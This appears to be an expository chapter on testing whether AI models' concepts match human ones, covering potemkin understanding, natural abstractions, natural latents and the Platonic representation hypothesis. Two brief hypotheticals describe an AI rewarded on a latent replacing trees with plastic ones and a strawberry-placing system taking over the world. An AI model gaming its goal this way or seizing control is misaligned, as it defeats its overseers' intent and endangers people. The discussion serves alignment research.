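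Like exams for people, all these tests use a limited number of questions. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that such exams work for people only because people misunderstand concepts in predictable ways. A model that passes the same exam may misunderstand the concept in a way no person would. They call this a "potemkin", after the villages said to have been only facades.

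Suppose we have 1,000 pictures and want to know whether someone understands "small". There are $2^{1000}$ ways to divide the pictures into small and not small, and ten correct answers still leave $2^{990}$ of them. But people might only confuse "small" with 15 other ideas, such as "narrow" or "far away". If each question rules out half of the remaining possibilities, four questions are enough to identify the right one. This reasoning fails for a model that applies "small" correctly to hearts and squares but not to ovals near a corner. Nobody would think to ask about those ovals, because no person makes that mistake.

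The researchers looked for such cases by asking language models to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models usually gave correct definitions but often failed to recognise, produce or edit examples. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an alternating rhyme scheme but filled in a line of a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that the word didn't rhyme.

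People can also define things they can't use. For example, someone can learn a grammar rule and then break it in conversation. The argument therefore needs evidence that people who give a correct definition make these mistakes much less often than models do, and the clearest evidence would come from giving people the same questions. A model may also fail to produce a rhyme because it is hard to write a line that fits the poem, not because its concept of rhyme is mistaken. Intervening on the model's latents could show whether the same representation of rhyme affects both its explanation and its choice of word.

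The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, so its error rates are weak evidence about current models. The argument doesn't depend on those rates, because even a model that rarely makes mistakes may make them on things a human exam doesn't test. Before relying on a short test, a tester has to find out what kinds of mistakes that particular model makes.

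## Judging whether a match will hold beyond the tested cases

Even a long test covers only a tiny share of the things a concept applies to. Two concepts can match on every tested item and still differ on unusual ones, so a tester needs some reason to expect the match to hold for untested items. One possible reason is that there are only a few good ways to divide up the world, so people and models end up with the same concepts.

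### Healthy trees and trees that look healthy

Suppose an image model has a latent that is high for healthy trees and low for sick or dead ones. On 1,000 test photographs, it agrees with a forester every time. The latent might track whether a tree is healthy. It might also track only whether a tree looks like the healthy ones in photographs, which mostly have full green crowns and stand in daylight. If the two properties coincide in all 1,000 photographs, the test can't tell them apart. New items could:

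| New item | Healthy tree? | Looks like a healthy tree in photographs? |
|---|---|---|
| larch in winter, with bare branches and live buds | yes | no |
| healthy oak at night under a red lamp | yes | no |
| dead oak covered in ivy | no | yes |
| leafy beech with decay fungus at its base | no | yes |
| plastic tree in a hotel lobby | no | yes |

Someone who knows about trees can judge their health from the buds, the ivy and the fungus because these are visible. A good plastic tree might fool the forester too, but that doesn't mean her concept of a healthy tree includes plastic ones, since she will change her mind as soon as she touches it. A tester can therefore compare how people and models respond to further evidence, such as a close-up of the leaves or a caption that mentions plastic. When the evidence shows that the tree is plastic, the value of a latent for healthy trees should fall,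 while the value of a latent for their usual appearance may not.

A latent that is high for both healthy and plastic trees might represent healthy trees and be wrong about the plastic ones, or it might represent "healthy tree or convincing imitation" and be right about both. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that methods based on covariance, which include common ways of comparing representations, can't distinguish the two possibilities, and suggests looking at how a system uses its representations in tasks.

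The difference matters most when someone uses the latent as a goal. An AI system rewarded for raising the latent's value could look after the trees, but it could also replace them with plastic ones.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The main reason to expect agreement on new cases is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set out in 2021. An abstraction, in his sense, is a summary of a system that leaves out most details but keeps what helps to predict other parts of the world. The hypothesis combines three claims:

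- **The world can be summarised compactly.** For most physical systems, a short summary contains nearly everything that matters far away. In a box of gas, collisions quickly amplify any uncertainty about the molecules' positions, so only quantities such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume remain useful for prediction. For a gear in a machine, the angle of rotation is usually enough.
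- **Human concepts are such summaries.** The objects and categories that people think and talk about, such as trees, are the ones that these summaries describe.
- **Many kinds of learner find them.** Brains, neural networks and other systems that learn to predict the same world arrive at roughly the same summaries.

Any of these could be true without the others. Wentworth tested the first claim on random networks of variables, in which each variable is a weighted sum of others plus some noise. Two distant regions of 110 variables shared only about three to ten dimensions of information. This supports the first claim for one simple kind of system, but it provides little evidence about the second, since people have no concepts for the parts of a random network. *Natural abstractions*, an overview, estimates that the field has the equivalent of only one to ten full-time researchers.

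Wentworth became interested in this question because he thinks human values depend on people's latents. People care about objects in their models of the world, such as trees and other people, and hardly anyone cares about the exact arrangement of particles. The goal "keep the trees healthy" therefore has no definite meaning for an AI system until something connects "tree" and "healthy" to the system's own latents. If the hypothesis is true, a capable system probably has suitable latents already, and engineers could find them and use them to define the goal. If it is false, the system's nearest latent might be one for trees that look healthy in photographs.

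Wentworth's personal estimate is that the things people care about are at least 85 per cent likely to be natural abstractions, but he is less sure about human values themselves, partly because they vary between cultures. Having the right concept also would not make a goal safe. In one of his examples, a system with the goal of putting a strawberry on a plate would produce a real strawberry if it had the right concept, but it might still take over the world to do so.

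### Natural latents

The claim that different learners find the same summaries needs a precise statement before anyone can prove it. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, provide one for two learners, Alice and Bob, who observe data in two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions. The first, mediation, requires the parts to be independent once we know the latent:

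$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

The other, redundancy, requires either part alone to be enough to recover the latent:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \le \varepsilon, \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits and $\varepsilon$ is small, or zero in the exact case.

Suppose we toss a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times in the morning and 1,000 times in the afternoon. Once we know the bias, the morning's tosses don't help us predict the afternoon's, so the bias satisfies mediation. It also approximately satisfies redundancy, because we can estimate the bias from either batch alone. If the chance of heads is 0.6, each batch will usually contain between 570 and 630 heads, which puts the estimate within about 0.03 of the true value. Wentworth and Lorell give a similar example with two sets of 500 rolls of a die.

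Other summaries of the tosses meet only one condition. We can usually tell from either batch whether heads or tails is more common, and Wentworth and Lorell calculate that the remaining uncertainty averages only 0.058 bits if all biases are equally likely beforehand. But this summary doesn't make the batches independent. Even if we know that heads is more common, seeing 900 heads in the morning would lead us to expect about 900 in the afternoon rather than 600. A complete record of the morning's tosses does make the batches independent, since it leaves nothing to learn about the morning, but we couldn't recover it from the afternoon's tosses.

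The theorem is that if one learner, Alice, has a natural latent and another, Bob, has a latent that satisfies mediation, then Bob's latent determines Alice's. Once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, the two parts of the data are independent, yet Alice can calculate her latent from either part and get the same answer. Two independent quantities can be equal every time only if neither varies, so Alice's latent has a single value for each value of Bob's. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents come with this guarantee, because Bob could use all of $X_1$ or all of $X_2$ as his latent, so Alice's has to be recoverable from each.

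If both latents are natural, each determines the other. Otherwise the translation may work in only one direction. For example, Bob can estimate the bias from a complete record of the morning's tosses, but Alice can't reconstruct his record from the bias. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the translation is simple. Alice's concept might be a complicated function of all of Bob's latents, which a linear probe would miss.

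Real people and models may not meet the assumptions. Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about the data, but people and image generators don't. The impossibility theorem for latents showed that even identical predictions don't determine the latents. The learners must therefore also agree on how to divide the data into parts, and Bob's latents must account for everything the parts have in common. A natural latent must also exist. The temperature of a gas comes close, because any sizeable portion of the gas reveals it and the portions are otherwise nearly independent. Health in trees fits less well, because a tree can have perfect leaves and rotten roots, so the leaves alone don't reveal its health.

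The approximate version of the theorem measures the mismatch between two latents as an average number of bits, so rare items barely affect it. If two yes-or-no latents disagree about one item in 10,000, the uncertainty about one given the other is at most 0.0015 bits, well below the 0.12 bits the theorem allows in Wentworth and Lorell's coin example. Alice's and Bob's latents could therefore satisfy the approximate guarantee and still disagree about every plastic tree.

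### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose a related idea, that trained networks with different objectives, data and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the hypothesis after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. They suggest that networks converge because fewer representations are suitable when a network must solve more tasks, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions.

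Their main measure compares nearest neighbours. To compare a vision model with a language model, they take photographs and captions from Wikipedia. For each photograph $i$, they find the $k$ photographs that the vision model places closest to it, $N_k^{\text{img}}(i)$. They do the same for its caption in the language model, then compute the overlap

$$s_i = \frac{\big|N_k^{\text{img}}(i) \cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)\big|}{k}$$

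and average it over all items.

Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks resembled one another more. Better language models also matched vision models more closely, although the highest score was only 0.16. With $k = 10$ and 1,024 items, that score means the two models shared about 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours on average, compared with 0.1 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

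They also show why convergence could happen in an idealised world where every observation corresponds to exactly one event. In that world, certain learners represent two events as similar to the extent that the events occur together more often than chance, whether the learners observe pictures or sentences. Real pictures and sentences don't correspond in this way, since there is no photograph of, for example, "I believe in the freedom of speech". *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives a newer theorem that models trained on different views of one world reach the same solution up to a rotation. Even under this theorem, an individual latent could still mix size and position.

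Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that similarity scores can make larger networks look more alike than they are. Wider layers raise some scores even for unrelated representations, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. The researchers shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions to estimate the scores expected by chance, including the effect of choosing the best layers, and corrected for it. The correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 on a measure of nearest neighbours. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

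Even the agreement on neighbours may be coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with more items. In a small collection, both models may pick the same car as another car's nearest neighbour because it is the only other car. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. With ten neighbours per item, the overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.135 for 1,024 items to 0.008 for 15 million. Pairs of vision models or pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the measure itself did not cause the drop. When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest one per cent of items as neighbours, agreement between vision and language stayed stable as the collection grew. The models share broad categories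 but arrange the items within them differently.

They also found that recent language models don't continue the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, 2026) reply that the trend returns with better captions. With detailed, human-written captions, scores on a general knowledge test correlated at 0.66 with agreement with a vision model across 21 language models. The correlation was still 0.59 after the researchers shortened the captions to a tenth of their length. Scores on a mathematics test showed no significant correlation. This is a good answer to the claim that the trend has stopped, but the study used 1,024 items and ten neighbours, so it doesn't show that agreement extends to fine distinctions. The best pairs of vision and language models scored a little over 0.3 on agreement, compared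 with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

Researchers also disagree about whether the gap will close. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that no linear map can align existing vision and language representations, and that larger models won't fix this because the cause lies in the data. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* reports that a text encoder with 109 million parameters agreed with vision models better than language models 660 times its size did. If both are right, the choice of training method can greatly improve agreement, but only up to a limit set by the data. A single score can't describe such partial agreement well, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes reporting which of many criteria two models satisfy.

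### Agreement among models and agreement with people

Even perfect agreement among models would not show that they agree with people. Image classifiers trained on standard photographs often rely on texture more than people do, and people rely more on shape. Texture and shape go together in ordinary photographs, but they conflict in an image of a cat with an elephant's skin, which several classifiers might all label an elephant. Muttenthaler and colleagues also found that a vision network's accuracy was almost unrelated to how well it matched human odd-one-out choices. Vision models may therefore grow more alike as they become more capable, without getting closer to people.

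Huh and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that the distances between colours in language models resemble the distances people perceive, and they got a similar arrangement from which colours occur together in photographs. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models share subtle distinctions that match human judgments. Colour is a favourable case for finding a match, though, because people's judgments of it depend on only a few dimensions and everyday pictures contain plenty of evidence about it.

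Shared training data could also explain the agreement. Koepke and colleagues write that the broad correspondence between vision and language is "expected from overlapping internet data". People chose what to photograph and what to write about, and a model that predicts captions has to learn the distinctions the caption writers made. This may help a tester who only needs a model to agree with people about ordinary photographs. But it weakens the case for expecting agreement elsewhere, since the data contain few examples of how people would judge things they have never photographed or described. There would be better evidence that people's categories come from the world if models arrived at them by learning from sensor data that people hadn't selected. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias among researchers, who often set out to build systems that resemble people.

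*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models agree without accepting the Platonic explanation. It objects that Huh and colleagues never make clear what the models are converging to, since a probability distribution over events is not itself a representation.

### Different languages, cultures and purposes

Languages, cultures and academic disciplines divide the world differently, even though human brains are so alike. This suggests that the world doesn't determine people's concepts. Traditional navigators in the Caroline Islands of Micronesia tracked their progress by picturing a reference island, sometimes an imaginary one, moving against the stars. Modern sailors picture a chart seen from above, and each group has had great difficulty understanding the other's method. Concepts also depend on people's purposes. American law once treated a landowner's property as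 extending upwards without limit, but changed this when aeroplanes made it impractical.

Wentworth replies that experience and values affect which abstractions someone uses, but not which ones are available. People who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but they will recognise it as a distinct kind of thing when they see it. He expects the available abstractions to be separate, with no natural concept that is only slightly different from "tree". Similarly, different methods might sort the same points into two, three or six clusters, but they won't produce every arrangement in between. He regards the change in property law as a correction to a poor definition, because people often have a clear concept that they can't define well.

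This reply affects how much a test can show. If only a few concepts resemble "healthy tree", a modest number of well-chosen items could rule out all but one, but if there is a continuous range, a latent could differ slightly from the human concept in ways that few items reveal. Critics of the hypothesis find a range more plausible. The best way to compress a picture, for instance, changes gradually with how much we mind each kind of error, and concepts may change in the same way with a learner's goals. The hypothesis should do best on natural kinds, but in the comparison of 41 languages mentioned at the start, words for natural kinds aligned less well than words for numbers and relatives. This is only indirect evidence against the hypothesis, because word meanings aren't the same as concepts.

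The case is weaker for concepts such as justice, which probably depend on people's social instincts and on the history that produced them. A learner could understand the physical world very well without sharing that history.

A more capable system might also use concepts that people lack. Similarly, some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, and a scientist from 200 years ago would have found quantum mechanics very hard to grasp. A model's concepts might become more human-like as it approaches human ability and less so beyond that point. Wentworth expects that people could learn most of a system's unfamiliar concepts, except those too large to fit in a human brain. He also points out that new knowledge doesn't have to replace old concepts, since people kept the concept of a tree after discovering that wood consists of cells.

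A system can keep the concept of a tree but stop using it for a particular decision. For example, it might manage a forest by predicting the flow of carbon and water, with no step that depends on whether individual trees are healthy. Results for one model therefore don't automatically apply to its successor, or to the same model after more training.

### Harder tests

Testers need to look for unusual items deliberately, because a random sample may contain too few of them. If a latent matches people's judgements on all 3,000 photographs in a random sample, we can be 95 per cent confident that it differs from them on fewer than about one in 1,000 photographs from the same source. The latent could still be wrong about many rare kinds of photograph, and the estimate doesn't apply to other sources.

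Tests on shifted data change the conditions under which the model must apply the concept. For trees, the tester could use pictures from another season or continent, infrared photographs or drawings. It is best to change one thing at a time and report each result separately, because an average over all the pictures could hide a complete failure on winter ones. Koepke and colleagues made the test harder in another way, by using larger collections, which added items that were closer together.

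The tester has to look for rare cases deliberately. Foresters can list conditions that beginners misjudge, such as ivy on a dead oak. The tester can also search a large collection for photographs on which two models with similar test scores disagree, and ask people about those. This finds cases no expert thought of, but it misses any mistake both models make.

Adversarial tests search for the model's mistakes. An algorithm can alter a photograph of a dead tree, with changes too small for people to notice, until the latent for healthy trees is high. If it succeeds, the latent responds to something that people ignore. The algorithm can also generate pictures that make the latent as high as possible, and the tester can ask people whether the pictures show healthy trees. If the search finds no mistakes, a better one still might.

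These tests are especially important for a latent that serves as a goal, because pursuing the goal is also a kind of search. Suppose the latent is badly wrong about one picture in 100,000 and gives those pictures its highest values. A random test of 3,000 photographs would have a 97 per cent chance of including none of them. But a system that searches a million pictures for the ten best examples of healthy trees would probably choose mostly wrong ones, because the million would include about ten such pictures and they would score highest.

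No finite number of tests can rule out every alternative, because some other concept will always give the same answers on the tested items and a different answer on the next one. Knowing how the model computes the latent can rule out many alternatives at once. If interventions show that the latent depends only on the colour of the crown, we can predict, without testing any pictures of ivy, that ivy will cause errors. If they show that it also responds to buds, bark and fungus in the right way, we have more reason to trust it on untested trees, although some other part of the computation might still matter in unusual conditions.

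Some items may have no human answer to match. A grove of aspens can be a single organism, with many trunks on one root system. If half the trunks are dead but the roots are sending up new shoots, people may disagree about whether it is a healthy tree, or even one tree. The tester can't score the latent on such a case until the people who will rely on the latent decide what "healthy" should mean there.
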